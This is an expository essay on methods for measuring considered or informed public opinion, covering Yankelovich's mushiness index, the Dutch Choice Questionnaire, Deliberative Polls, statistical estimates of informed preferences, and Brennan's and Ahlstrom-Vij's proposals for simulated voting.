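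All four questions rely on self-reports. Someone who has read many false claims about vaccines may feel very well informed, discuss the subject every day and never waver. The former head of the firm, writing for MediaPost, acknowledges that firm views can be misinformed or radical. The index also covers only part of what Yankelovich later meant by judgment. It measures firmness, which is related to stability, but not whether a respondent's views are contradictory or whether she accepts their consequences.

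The closest thing to an independent evaluation of the index is Smith (1982), *Attitude Constraint as a Function of Non-Affective Dimensions*, which tested similar questions, chosen partly with the index as a model. It used the General Social Survey, a large national survey that asked Americans about abortion and the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional guarantee of equality between the sexes. The survey also asked how important each issue was to them, how much information they had, and how likely they were to change their minds. Smith reasoned that attitudes on two such closely related issues should show some connection among people with real attitudes, but not among people with non-attitudes.

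He measured the connection with gamma, a statistic that is 0 when two sets of ranked answers are unrelated and 1 when they agree perfectly in order. Gamma was 0.43 and 0.48 in the two groups that scored low on none of the three questions. It averaged 0.31 among groups that scored low on one, and about zero among those that scored low on two. This pattern supported the approach, except that the group with low scores on all three had a gamma of 0.22. Smith found this surprising and suggested that it might be a quirk of the data. Education had a separate effect. Among people with high scores on the added questions, gamma was 0.52 for those who had been to college and 0.32 for those who had not finished high school.

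The question about importance also did not work as intended. Among people who called the amendment one of the most important issues, 73% said they were unlikely to change their minds about it. The figure fell to 34% among those who called it "not very important" but rose to 60% among those who said it was not important at all. Smith suspected that many in this last group strongly opposed the amendment and were using the question to call it worthless.

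His study provides only indirect evidence about volatility because he did not interview the same people again to see whether those who said their opinions were firm kept them.

### Objections and replies

The theory of stages is a practitioner's generalisation from decades of polling, and it allows for almost any pattern of opinion. In 1992 Yankelovich said that judgment on a complex issue takes at least ten years. In 2004 he said that it can take weeks, or centuries in cases such as slavery and women's rights, and that issues can get stuck for decades. This may well be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because the theory fits health-care opinion that does not move for thirty years as well as opinion that moves in a month.

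An earlier example shows how much a finding of public judgment can depend on the interpreter. In his 1984 essay *Science and the Public Process*, Yankelovich noted that 80% to 90% of Americans had great faith in science and technology in the 1950s and early 1960s. Support fell to 52% by the mid-1970s, but by the 1980s more than 80% thought that science brought more benefits than problems. He concluded that the public had worked through the issue, moving from naive acceptance to naive rejection and then to balanced judgment. But the first and last percentages, though they come from different questions, are about the same, so they cannot show that the later opinion was wiser. The decline had also been steepest among college students, and the students of 1984 were different people, so opinion could have changed because one generation replaced another, without any individual working through the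 issue.

In *Toward Wiser Public Judgment* (2010), a book he produced with Will Friedman, Yankelovich replied mainly by drawing on practical experience. The contributors describe how organisations such as Public Agenda and the National Issues Forums try to move citizens along a "learning curve". Viewpoint Learning, another of these organisations, which Yankelovich founded, ran Choicework Dialogues. In these, about 40 people spent eight hours on an issue and answered a survey near the start and again at the end. Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation, reports some large changes in their answers. In New Mexico, support for spending more on young children, even at the expense of health and public safety, fell from 77% to 56%. In Canada, support for an overhaul of primary care rose from 56% to 79%.

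Participedia treats these changes as a sign of genuine deliberation, but KFF produced a larger fall by presenting a single argument. The few cases in which pollsters also surveyed the wider public provide more useful evidence. According to Participedia, participants' answers resembled the public's on matters they had not worked through and differed substantially on matters they had. This suggests that the participants were not unusual to begin with and that the dialogues changed their views. It does not separate the effect of weighing the choices from that of the workbook or the other people in the room.

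Another objection is that people may copy a firm opinion from political leaders. Hochschild (2012), in *Should the Mass Public Follow Elite Opinion?*, discusses Zaller's finding that the public usually follows elites when elites agree with one another. Sometimes this turns out well. Between 1960 and 1990, the share of Americans who connected smoking with cancer rose from about half to nearly everyone, after repeated government reports. But in the first half of the twentieth century, the public also followed its leaders on racial science and the exclusion of Asian immigrants. These opinions lasted for decades, so they cannot have been mushy.

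Yankelovich did not want to count dogma as judgment. He worried in 2004 that people who listened only to media they agreed with were becoming more dogmatic, and he admired the philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea of "representative thinking", which means considering an issue from several points of view. This answers the objection, but only by adding a requirement about how people reached their opinions. A survey that checks for stability, consistency and acceptance of the consequences would not show whether a respondent had ever considered another point of view.

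The test of consequences has a weakness in the case of racial exclusion, whose supporters could easily accept the consequences because most of the harm fell on other people. The test would work only if someone made them consider those people, and it matters who does this. When Yankelovich described the fall in support for the Clinton plan, he mentioned costs and inconvenience, but not the consequences of leaving millions of people uninsured. A pollster who pressed the plan's opponents about the uninsured might have moved some of them toward supporting it.

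In a Choicework Dialogue, a project team decides which consequences to put in the workbook. Von Lieres and Kahane, whose 2007 critique Participedia summarises, objected that this gives political and social elites control over the values and policies under discussion, and that marginalised groups have little influence on the content even when they take part. The team invites experts and interested groups to comment on a draft, however, and the participants set the policy objectives themselves. Yankelovich also thought that each option should appear in its best light. That protects people against a slanted account of the options, but it does not help them notice an option or a drawback that the team left out.

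## Surveys that make people reflect first: the Choice Questionnaire and the Deliberative Poll

Yankelovich's tests apply to opinions people already hold. A pollster can instead have people study the issue and the options as part of the survey, before they answer. The Choice Questionnaire, which researchers at the University of Amsterdam designed in the early 1980s, gives people written information and a procedure for weighing it, and they work through it alone. In a Deliberative Poll, which the American political scientist James Fishkin developed, a few hundred people usually spend a weekend discussing an issue and questioning experts before they answer. Both methods use large random samples and count individual answers at the end.

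### The Choice Questionnaire

In the early 1980s the Dutch government faced strong opposition outside parliament to nuclear power, so it organised a national debate on how the country should generate its electricity. Neijens, de Ridder and Saris (1992), in *An instrument for collecting informed opinions*, describe the questionnaire they designed for this debate. A steering committee with members from different sides consulted interest groups and held public hearings, then wrote a report on the options and their consequences. The committee also had the final say on the information in the questionnaire.

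Respondents had to choose three of six options, so they could not support or reject them all. The options were fixed amounts of natural gas, oil, coal, nuclear power and wind energy, plus a conservation programme. Any three would provide enough electricity, so there were 20 possible answers.

Each option came with a card listing six to nine consequences and how likely each was. The gas card covered electricity prices, revenue for the Dutch treasury, the world's remaining gas, climate change, air pollution and acid rain. If experts disagreed about a consequence, the card gave their different opinions. Respondents then followed four steps.

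1. They marked any consequence they considered unimportant.
2. They labelled each of the others an advantage or a disadvantage and gave it a number, using 400 for one that was neither great nor small.
3. They added up the advantages of each option and, separately, its disadvantages.
4. They looked at all six cards and chose three options.

Joan could approach the defence question in the same way. Suppose the government could pay for new equipment either with an extra penny on income tax or with money from the health service. She rates the equipment +500 on both cards, the loss of £170 a year −300 on the tax card, and longer waits for operations −1,500 on the health card. The totals are +200 for the tax and −1,000 for the health cut. She may still choose the health cut, because respondents do not have to follow their totals.

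In May 1983 interviewers visited a random sample of Dutch adults, took each person through an example and left the booklet with them for a week. Of 1,574 respondents, 1,243 completed every task, and they were slightly younger and better educated than the rest.

Neijens and colleagues called a choice consistent if the respondent picked the three options that came out best after subtracting disadvantages from advantages. By this measure, 68% chose consistently, whereas about 5% would have done so by picking at random. They also tested versions of the questionnaire that gave people less help.

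| Help people had before choosing | Consistent choices |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Information to read | 48% |
| Information, and the task of rating each consequence | 57% |
| Information, ratings and totals for each option | 68% |

Respondents in the less-assisted groups also rated the consequences, but the first two groups did so after choosing. Neijens and colleagues concluded that reading, rating and adding up each contributed about ten percentage points. The comparison has some flaws. The people in the 57% group had already chosen once without information, and some may have stuck to their first answer. Some in the 68% group may have copied their best totals into the answer box, which takes little judgment. But more than half of the people who only read the information made choices that conflicted with their own ratings, which supports Yankelovich's view that information is not enough.

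Another worry is that people choose an option first and then invent ratings to justify it. If they did, they would rate every consequence of a favourite option generously and every consequence of a disliked one harshly, so the ratings on a card would be strongly correlated. Neijens and colleagues found little sign of this, since the average correlation was only 0.20.

The questionnaire produced different results from an ordinary poll. People who chose without information picked the familiar fuels, coal and oil, more often and conservation, nuclear power and wind less often. When the same people later read and rated the information, 48% changed at least one of their three options, though nobody changed all three. Some of these changes were probably the random switching that Jenke and King describe, but we can't tell how many, because no group answered twice without information in between.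 Random switching is less likely to explain the difference between the two separate samples.

A later experiment, *A critical test of the choice questionnaire for collecting informed public opinions* (1997), gave respondents different information and found that they made significantly different choices. So people respond to the content of the cards, not just to the exercise of rating things. This gives the people who write the cards a good deal of power. An honest mistake on the nuclear card could have influenced all 1,243 respondents.

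Dutch researchers have since used the method, under the name Information-Choice Questionnaire, to study carbon dioxide capture and storage. In *Informed and uninformed public opinions on CO2-capture and storage technologies*, 995 people received expert information and another 327 answered an ordinary questionnaire. Most of the public was unaware of the technology, yet people without information still tended to give opinions about it, much as Converse would have predicted. According to *Informed public opinions on CO2 mitigation options in the Netherlands*, from CATO, a Dutch research programme on the technology, such opinions are unstable and do not predict people's later opinions.

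CATO (2014) also reported that experts with different backgrounds and affiliations could agree on balanced information, and that people based their evaluations largely on this information and very little on their values. This finding fits poorly with Yankelovich's view that conflicts between values were the hard part. Carbon storage may raise fewer moral conflicts than health care does. But the format may also leave less room for values, because people rate the consequences that experts have selected. Someone who thinks it is wrong to leave waste for future generations can express this with a large negative number only if a card mentions future generations.

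### Measuring the quality of an opinion

Researchers call what they are trying to improve "opinion quality", the subject of Price and Neijens' *Opinion quality in public opinion research* (1997). They can measure it in several ways, and the results can differ for the same person. Checking whether a person's choice matches her ratings is close to Yankelovich's test of consistency, but it does not show whether her choice will last or whether she would accept the consequences in real life.

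van Knippenberg and Daamen (1996), in *Providing Information in Public Opinion Surveys*, measured both consistency and stability. They gave an updated questionnaire to 991 Dutch adults, who chose two of six ways to secure the electricity supply. The rules allowed ten combinations. Among people with the most education, 55% chose the combination that came out best in their own ratings, compared with 46% of those with the least. Involvement mattered too, since the figure was 54% for people who cared more about energy and 47% for those who cared less.

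The difference in stability was larger. Two months later, 202 of the respondents faced the same choice again, without any information. Their score was the number of their two chosen options that had changed, from 0 to 2. The average was 0.51 for people with the most education, 0.77 for the middle group and 1.13 for those with the least.

Someone who picked at random from the ten combinations on both occasions would change 1.24 options on average. The probability that a given option appears in both answers is the square of the share of combinations that include it. For the six options these squares add up to 0.76, and 2 − 0.76 = 1.24. The least educated group averaged 1.13, only slightly better than chance. Some of them may have judged well and then forgotten what was on the cards, but a government that acted on their first answers could have found that many people no longer held them.

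The least educated people also reported that the questionnaire had changed their views the most. Across the whole sample, these self-reports were almost unrelated to how well people's choices matched their ratings or how stable their choices were. This is a problem for measures like the mushiness index, which ask people how informed and how firm they feel. The newer Deliberative Reason Index measures whether people who agree about the reasons also agree about the policy.

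### How a Deliberative Poll works

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which runs Deliberative Polls, attributes much of the public's lack of information to "rational ignorance" in *What is Deliberative Polling®?*. One person's opinion hardly affects a decision in a country of millions, so she has little reason to study the issue. Her contribution matters more in a group of a dozen people.

In a Deliberative Poll, organisers survey a random sample, then invite people from it to an event. An advisory committee whose members hold opposing views checks the briefing materials for balance. At the event, participants discuss the issue in small groups with trained moderators, and each group agrees on questions to put to a panel of competing experts. Participants then answer the original survey again. They do not vote or try to reach a consensus, and their answers are confidential, which should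 reduce the pressure to agree with the group.

According to the Center for Deliberative Democracy's *Energy Choices* (2010), participants' answers after deliberating show what the wider public would conclude if it too could study and discuss the issue. The participants did reflect, but the claim about everyone else is hypothetical. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont disputes whether such conclusions should carry any authority for people who took no part.

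### Electricity in Texas

Between 1996 and 1998, eight electricity companies serving Texas held Deliberative Polls of their customers, and state law came to require the companies to consult the public on their plans. About 175 to 250 people attended each poll. The Center for Deliberative Democracy reports that, averaged across the eight polls, the share of participants willing to pay more each month for wind and solar power rose from 52% to 84%. The extra payment was $2 to $5 a month, according to The Texas Tribune's *How Public Got Behind TX Wind Power* (2013).

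Lehr, Guild and colleagues (2003) give a more detailed account in *Listening to Customers*, based on observing more than 100 of the small-group discussions. Before the meetings, renewable energy was by far the most popular answer when customers chose which option their company should pursue first. After the meetings, the share choosing renewables fell in many of the polls, sometimes dramatically, while the share choosing energy efficiency rose in all eight. Lehr and colleagues think the participants realised that renewables could not meet all of a company's needs and that efficiency was cheap and easy.

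Yet people became willing to pay more for both renewables and efficiency. The median extra payment for renewables ranged from $1 to $5 a month before the meetings and from $1.50 to $6.50 afterwards. For efficiency, the median had been zero in all but one poll, and it rose to between $1 and $3. Many participants who had named very large sums reduced them, and many who had offered little or nothing offered more. Lehr and colleagues heard participants describe renewables as an investment that would make the technology cheaper. This might explain why people would pay more for an option they no longer put first.

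These changes are better evidence of judgment than the rise from 52% to 84%, because a stirring speech about wind farms could have made people more generous but would not have made them move renewables down their list.

Lehr and colleagues warned that customers usually spend less than they say they will in surveys, and treated the dollar amounts from the polls only as a sign of how much people valued each option. One company, Central Power and Light, went back to its participants more than a year later and explained a planned wind farm that would add 25 to 50 cents to each monthly bill. The participants found this acceptable. No group was there to put pressure on them, so the result is some evidence that their views had lasted. But the company that wanted the wind farm provided the information, and the charge was far smaller than the sums people had named at the meeting.

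Lehr and colleagues report results from before and after the meetings, but none from a control group, so some of the change might have happened anyway. A single news story is unlikely to explain the change, since similar changes occurred in eight places over two years, with different speakers.

Participants also learned less than one might hope. According to the Center for Deliberative Democracy, Central Power and Light's customers answered an average of 29% of knowledge questions correctly before the event and 45% after it, which is still less than half. West Texas Utilities' customers improved from 40% to 69%.

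### America in One Room

Fishkin and his colleagues held a national Deliberative Poll, America in One Room, in Dallas in September 2019. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that 526 registered voters from around the country met from Thursday to Sunday to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They stayed in the same small groups of about 13 people and rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after the event. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions at about the same times without attending or receiving the briefing materials.

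The researchers classified 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans the other, and most members of each party who took a position were on the same side as their own extremists. The table gives the average scores for five of these proposals.

| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after |
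|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3, 2.4 | 7.1, 4.7 |
| Continue protecting people who came to the US illegally as children | 8.7, 9.3 | 4.6, 6.1 |
| Commit to the Paris climate agreement | 8.9, 9.1 | 3.7, 4.5 |
| Require zero carbon emissions from cars, trucks and buses | 6.9, 6.1 | 3.3, 3.2 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1, 7.9 | 3.5, 3.0 |

Some of these changes were very large. Among Republicans, support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and support for protecting people who arrived as children rose from 36% to 61%. The control group's views changed very little, so news events or the experience of answering the survey twice cannot explain most of the difference. Almost all of the changes on immigration remained statistically significant when the researchers accounted for the control group.

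The parties' average scores moved slightly further apart on the Green New Deal and on expanding oil and gas production. By this measure, Persuasion's *Deliberation Can Save Democracy* is wrong to claim that all 26 polarised proposals showed significant depolarisation.

Fishkin and colleagues had reasons to expect the parties to move closer. People who hear only their own side's arguments tend to become more extreme, and the event exposed participants to both sides. People also reason more carefully when they expect to explain themselves to others. But convergence does not establish good judgment, since two parties can converge on a mistake. On refugees, Republicans moved towards the middle while Democrats moved away from it, and the scores do not show which party had thought harder. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence them, which suggests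 that the moderators were neutral but does not rule out pressure from other participants.

The researchers surveyed both groups again about a year later. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues found significant differences between the groups in how they intended to vote. According to Persuasion, participants voted overwhelmingly in line with the views they held after the weekend, and a 2021 event on climate and energy had a similar effect on voting in the midterm elections a year later. But according to PolicyEd (2022), an educational website, participants became more moderate in the short run and more active in civil society in the long run, but eventually returned to their old views. If this is right, the weekend did not produce opinions that pass Yankelovich's test of stability, though it may still have affected how people voted.

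### Adequate and equal opportunities

O'Flynn and Sood used data from 14 Deliberative Polls to assess the method by Dahl's criteria. On average, about a quarter of the people invited attended. Attendance was 92% in a local poll in China, about 12% in a Greek poll and 4.1% in an Argentine one.

Low attendance does not necessarily violate the criterion of enlightened understanding, because Dahl required only the opportunity to reach it. Organisers need to know whether people stayed away by choice or because of work or childcare, which they cannot learn from the attendance rate. In Greece the share of women was 23% lower among participants than in the sample that organisers recruited from, which suggests that attending was harder for women. Organisers sometimes pay people to attend, but O'Flynn and Sood complain that they tend to do so when they have the money, not when payment is needed to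 improve the sample.

People who do attend may not have equal opportunities to learn either. Among those who arrive knowing little, the better educated learn more than the less educated. By Dahl's criterion, this gap is a problem only if the materials or discussions suited educated people better. Dahl's imaginary information service would have addressed this by offering several levels of difficulty. O'Flynn and Sood similarly suggest giving extra help, such as videos, to people who find the materials hard.

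The composition of the small groups is another source of inequality. People learn more facts in groups with more knowledgeable members or more varied opinions, so random assignment leaves some people in groups where they learn less. O'Flynn and Sood recommend balancing the groups by knowledge and policy preferences. They also note that nobody checks what participants tell one another, so participants may learn things that are false.

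Time limits affect whether an opportunity is adequate. If a group of 13 at America in One Room spent one 90-minute session on each issue, each member could speak for about seven minutes on that issue, or around 45 seconds per proposal. But in two online polls, many participants hardly spoke, and knowledgeable people spoke far more than the rest. Moderating software could give everyone equal speaking time, but it could not give a shy person something to say or make the others listen to her.

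About two-thirds of the factual learning happens before the small-group discussions begin. This seems to be good for equality, because a council could post a briefing booklet to every household but could not bring every household to an event. But the booklet might teach people much less if they had no event to attend, since participants may read it carefully because they expect to discuss it with strangers. People who read alone also learn mainly the facts that suit their existing views. The group discussions mostly correct this bias, so the remaining third of the learning may be especially valuable.

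O'Flynn and Sood also suggest that organisers survey participants several times during the event to judge whether they have had enough time, on the theory that opinions will change more slowly as people approach a fully informed view. This would give "adequate" a practical meaning, which Dahl never did. But opinions can stop changing because people are tired, or because they have heard only one side.

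The Choice Questionnaire is more accessible. Joan could fill it in at home during the week, between shifts, and about four in five of the Dutch respondents completed it. The Sociometric Research Foundation's *The Choice Questionnaire* says that a government could give it to the whole population, but considers a sample sufficient because of the cost. A sample is enough to measure informed opinion, but Dahl's criterion concerns the opportunities of every citizen, and a sample would give most people no new opportunity. Sending everyone the same questionnaire would not be enough either, since the least educated Dutch respondents made choices that matched their ratings less often and were less stable over time.

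### Weighing costs, hearing reasons and following the group

The Choice Questionnaire is better than the Deliberative Poll at making people face trade-offs. Respondents had to choose exactly three energy options, so they could not demand cheap electricity and clean air while refusing every way of providing them. At America in One Room, participants rated each proposal separately, so someone could give 10 to a tax cut and 10 to an expensive new programme. The Texas polls were closer to the Choice Questionnaire in this respect, because customers ranked the options. Any Deliberative Poll could ask participants to choose between options or rank them.

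A Deliberative Poll is better than the questionnaire at showing people how a policy looks to someone else. Joan can read on a card that cheaper equipment puts soldiers at risk, but in a Deliberative Poll a soldier's mother might be in her small group and could answer her questions. Other participants may also raise a consequence that the experts left out. With the questionnaire, the committee has to anticipate every consequence that matters to people, which the Dutch committee tried to do by holding hearings first.

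When opinions change at a Deliberative Poll, it is hard to tell how much of the change came from learning and how much from the group. The participants share a room, a set of experts and a weekend, while a control group that stays at home experiences none of these. As in Dahl's minipopulus, even small influences among members reduce the independent evidence. If the final views of people in the same group were correlated at 0.05, the 526 participants would provide about as much information as 526 / (1 + 12 × 0.05), or roughly 330, people who had reflected separately. The briefing materials and expert sessions could also correlate views across all the groups. People who complete the questionnaire alone cannot persuade one another, though they share the same cards.

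Results from the two methods also appear to conflict on whether discussion is necessary. Fishkin and colleagues say that when earlier Deliberative Polls tested the components separately, people who only received information showed little or no change of opinion. In the Dutch study, almost half of the respondents changed their choice without discussing anything in the survey. Rating the consequences may have some of the effect that Fishkin attributes to discussion, since it makes people do more than skim the page. The subject may matter as well, because few people choose a position on coal out of party loyalty.

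An experiment could test these explanations by randomly assigning people to read information on the same issue, to read and rate it, or to read and discuss it. Researchers would then ask everyone to choose again a few months later. They could also survey the discussion group between the reading and the first meeting, to see how many people had changed their minds before any discussion.

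## Statistical estimates of what an informed public would want

Choice Questionnaires and Deliberative Polls inform people before measuring their opinions. Political scientists have also estimated informed opinion from ordinary surveys, which don't teach respondents anything. They compare people who know a lot about politics with similar people who know little, and use the difference to predict what everyone would say if they all knew a lot. This method could predict Joan's informed opinion of the defence tax even if she never thought about it again.

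### How the estimate works

The analyst needs a survey that records each respondent's opinion on a policy, their background (such as age, income, religion and party) and their score on a short quiz about politics. She then takes four steps.

1. She fits a statistical model that predicts people's opinions from their background, their quiz score and the interaction between the two. The interaction allows knowledge to have different effects on different kinds of people.
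2. She sets every respondent's quiz score to the maximum and leaves their background unchanged.
3. She uses the model to predict how likely each respondent would be to support the policy with the new score.
4. She averages these probabilities across all respondents.

Let *k*ᵢ be respondent *i*'s quiz score on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *x*ᵢ be a background characteristic. The probability that the respondent supports the policy is

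Pr(*y*ᵢ = 1) = *F*(*α* + *βk*ᵢ + *γx*ᵢ + *δk*ᵢ*x*ᵢ)

where *F* is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, and the analyst estimates the four Greek letters from the survey. A real model has a *γ* and a *δ* for each characteristic. Setting every *k*ᵢ to 1 and averaging over all *N* respondents gives the estimate of informed support:

(1/*N*) Σ *F*(*α* + *β* + *γx*ᵢ + *δx*ᵢ)

The difference between this estimate and the support that people actually reported is known as the information effect.

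In the following invented example, the public consists of two groups of equal size, and everyone is either informed or uninformed.

| | Group A | Group B | Whole public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who are informed | 25% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Support among the uninformed | 60% | 30% | 48% |
| Support among the informed | 40% | 50% | 46.7% |
| Actual support | 55% | 40% | 47.5% |
| Estimated informed support | 40% | 50% | 45% |

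With only two groups and two levels of knowledge, the curve *F* is unnecessary, and the model in percentages is 60 − 20*k* − 30*x* + 40*kx*, where *x* is 0 for group A and 1 for group B. Setting *k* to 1 gives support of 40% in group A and 50% in group B. Support falls by 15 points in group A and rises by 10 in group B, but it falls by only 2.5 points in the whole public because the two changes mostly cancel out.

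The estimate weights each group by its share of the population. Reporting only the 46.7% support among informed people would give group B's views too much weight, because group B has twice as many informed members as group A.

Suppose the analyst had left out the interaction and fitted a straight-line model in which knowledge had the same effect on everyone. The two opposite effects would combine into a small positive one, and the estimate would be about 49%. She would conclude that information makes the public more favourable to the policy, when her data suggest the reverse.

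### Votes and policy opinions

According to two theories, an election might turn out the same even if most voters are badly informed. Uninformed voters may use shortcuts, such as a candidate's party, to vote as they would with full information. Or they may make mistakes that cancel out across millions of votes. The political scientist Larry Bartels tested both theories in *Uninformed Votes* (1996), using surveys from the six American presidential elections between 1972 and 1992. He measured knowledge by the interviewer's rating of how well informed each respondent seemed.

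On average, a voter's probability of choosing a given candidate differed by about ten percentage points from the model's prediction for the same voter with full information. Many of these differences cancelled out, but Democrats still did almost two points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and incumbents almost five points better. A fully informed electorate would nevertheless have chosen the same winner in each of the six elections. Bartels later wrote in *The Irrational Electorate*, in The Wilson Quarterly, that the actual votes fell about halfway between fully informed choices and coin flips.

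Informed voters have more room to change the result when an election has more parties. *The case for modelled democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) cites simulations in which informed voters would probably have changed the outcome of one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones. These simulations keep the parties and candidates as they were, although parties facing an informed electorate would probably have offered different policies.

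*Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (Althaus 1998) applied the method to policy questions from American election surveys in 1988 and 1992. It found that surveys often misrepresent the mix of opinions in a society, both because people know little on average and because some groups know much less than others. Althaus's 2003 book, *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, covered more questions. Ahlstrom-Vij reports that the average effect in the book was 12.8 percentage points for individuals and 6.5 points for the public as a whole, so about half of the individual change cancelled out. The changes reversed or otherwise altered the collective preference on nearly half of the questions about governance.

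Althaus' simulated public was less conservative than the real one on the environment and equal rights but more conservative on moral issues and the limits of government, so knowledge did not consistently favour one side. The average individual effect of knowledge was 14.6 points on abortion, slightly more than the 13.8 points on health care. This is surprising if opinions on abortion depend mostly on values and opinions on health care mostly on facts.

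In *The Impact of Information Effects*, a chapter of the same book, Althaus connected his work to an old dispute about how to tell when people's opinions conflict with their interests. Marx thought an observer could identify a group's interests regardless of what its members said they wanted. Dahl instead defined a person's interests as what that person would choose with the fullest attainable understanding. A simulated opinion looks like an attempt to measure this, but a perfect score on a political quiz is far from full understanding, and the simulation might not even show what people would think with a perfect score.

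### Whether knowledge explains the difference

The method assumes that if uninformed people learned more, they would come to hold the same views as informed people who share their background. They might not, because people who follow politics may differ from others with the same background in ways that surveys don't measure, such as being more argumentative or trusting the government less. Some may also have learned about politics because they already held a strong opinion.

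In the invented example, suppose the informed members of group A oppose the policy because many of them run small businesses, which the survey did not ask about. Teaching the other members about politics would not change their minds, and support in group A would stay at 55%. If knowledge has the estimated effect in group B, informed support in the whole public would be 52.5%, a majority, rather than 45%. The survey data would be the same whether knowledge or business ownership explained the opposition among group A's informed members.

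An experiment can avoid this problem by choosing at random who receives the information. *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (Gilens, 2001) combined such experiments with ordinary survey analysis to study the effect of specific facts, such as whether crime was rising or falling and how much of the federal budget went to foreign aid. Gilens found that ignorance of these facts led many Americans to hold political views they would not otherwise have held. This supports the premise of Bartels' and Althaus' estimates that ignorance changes opinions.

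But Gilens also found that measures of general political knowledge did not adequately capture the effect of specific facts. Someone can know who the Speaker of the House is and still believe that foreign aid takes up a fifth of the budget. The facts had their greatest effect on people with the most general knowledge, who seemed better able to use them. Bartels' and Althaus' models treat these people as fully informed. If a fact about crime can still change their views on crime policy, the models do not show what an informed public would think about that policy.

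Ahlstrom-Vij defends the quizzes as a sign of wider knowledge. People who know a lot about one area of politics tend to know a lot about others, and scales of as few as five questions correlate with interviewers' ratings and with how much people participate in politics. This is good evidence that the quizzes measure something real. He also points out that the estimated effects are larger for groups that usually know less, such as high-school dropouts and people in rural areas. But this is weak support, because the method raises everyone to the same score, which changes low scores the most.

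He also considers the objection that a quiz misses what people know from experience, such as what it is like to go hungry. He replies that the model keeps this knowledge by holding income, race and similar characteristics constant. This works only if the well-informed people in a category have had the same experiences as the rest. For example, the women of Joan's age and income who get full marks may be the ones who do not work nights.

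Another problem is that the survey doesn't make anyone face a trade-off. Respondents with perfect scores answered the same brief question as everyone else, perhaps with as little thought. Like the people YouGov surveyed, they may want more spent on defence but reject most of the ways of paying for it. The model could predict how Joan would answer a pollster if she knew more about politics, but Yankelovich wanted to know what she would say after weighing her tax bill and her mother's operation. An analyst could get closer to this by asking respondents to choose between options. The result would still be an estimate of an informed person's first reaction to a hard choice, which may differ from their judgment after a week.

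### A comparison with Deliberative Polls

Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, compared the statistical estimates with the results of deliberative polling, using the same sample for both. The two methods gave broadly similar results. Both indicated that political awareness strongly affects individuals' opinions in several prominent policy areas. Most of these effects cancelled out, so collective opinion usually changed only modestly, but it changed substantially on a significant minority of issues. Sturgis took the similarity as some support for both methods.

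Agreement between the statistical estimates and Deliberative Poll results is the best evidence that the estimates resemble the views people reach after learning and discussion, because the two methods could have failed for different reasons. A group can sway its members in a Deliberative Poll, which does not affect the statistical estimate. Unmeasured differences between informed and uninformed people can distort the estimate, but a Deliberative Poll avoids this problem by comparing the same people before and after the event.

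But two methods can easily agree when both find little change, so the issues where collective opinion moved a lot are a harder test. Two estimates can also agree about the whole public but disagree about which individuals changed their minds. In the invented example, a Deliberative Poll might also end with 45% support, but with both groups having moved to 45% rather than one to 40% and the other to 50%. A government that wanted only the national figure could ignore this difference, but it would matter to anyone trying to predict Joan's view.

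The comparison also creates a difficulty for Ahlstrom-Vij, who follows Althaus in doubting that a Deliberative Poll makes people informed in the relevant sense. In their view, an informed person has political knowledge and habits of thought that take more than a couple of days to acquire. If so, it is puzzling that a few days of learning and the statistical model lead to similar results. Perhaps a short course on the issue has much the same effect as years of following politics, or perhaps neither changes the public's overall view very much on most issues.

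### Brennan's enlightened preference voting

The American philosopher Jason Brennan has proposed using this kind of estimate to decide elections. Everyone would vote, take a quiz on basic political facts and report their demographic characteristics. Officials would then calculate how the public would have voted if everyone had scored perfectly on the quiz, and the winner of the simulated election would take office. Brennan briefly described the idea as "government by simulated oracle" in his 2016 book *Against Democracy* and defended it as "enlightened preference voting" in a 2022 chapter, *In Defense of Epistocracy*. Epistocracy is a system that gives more political power to people who know more.

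In 2011 Brennan argued for a simpler form of epistocracy, which would restrict the vote to citizens who could demonstrate competence. Estlund had objected that defenders of epistocracy commit the "expert/boss fallacy" by treating superior knowledge as enough to justify power over others. According to Econlib (2011), Brennan agreed that superior knowledge is not enough. He argued instead that incompetent people can be denied power because others have a right not to be subject to high-stakes decisions by incompetent and morally unreasonable people.

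Restricting the vote also faces what Estlund calls the demographic objection. Educated people are more likely to be wealthy and white, so they may share biases that outweigh the benefits of their education. Enlightened preference voting is less vulnerable to this objection because it still counts a poor voter who fails the quiz as a poor voter. The model predicts her vote mainly from the votes of better-informed people like her.

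The proposal still requires someone to decide what voters need to know. *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy* (Landa and Pevnick, 2019) describes a standard objection to epistocracy, that people can reasonably disagree about who counts as more competent. A quiz on economics and a quiz on the history of racial discrimination would pick out different voters, and probably produce different simulated winners. Brennan would let randomly selected citizens write the quiz, which would at least stop the government from rigging it. But he also thinks most citizens know too little to vote well, so it may seem odd to trust them to write the quiz. He could reply that writing the quiz is easier than taking it, since people can recognise that voters should know the unemployment rate without knowing it themselves.

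Landa and Pevnick argue that representative democracy is a defensible form of epistocracy. Voters already give more power to a few people and can take it away at the next election.

Brookings' *Rise of the Libertarian Technocrats*, a critical review of Brennan's *Against Democracy*, questions whether the idea that the people "rule" should be taken literally. If elections are mainly a way to replace a government peacefully, matching informed preferences matters less than getting the losers to accept the result. A losing party can watch officials count ballots, but it would find defeat harder to accept if a statistical simulation overrode a count it had won. In *Let's Keep Democracy*, Brennan describes democratic governments as generally the best performers so far and urges people to look for something better, though he does not call for replacing existing systems immediately.

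### Ahlstrom-Vij's modelled democracy

Ahlstrom-Vij defends much the same idea, which he calls modelled democracy, but because everyone keeps the vote, he denies that it is a form of epistocracy. He presents his paper as a pilot study, meant only to show that the proposal deserves further investigation. He takes his standard of success from Estlund, who holds that a political arrangement is legitimate only if it is not open to reasonable objections.

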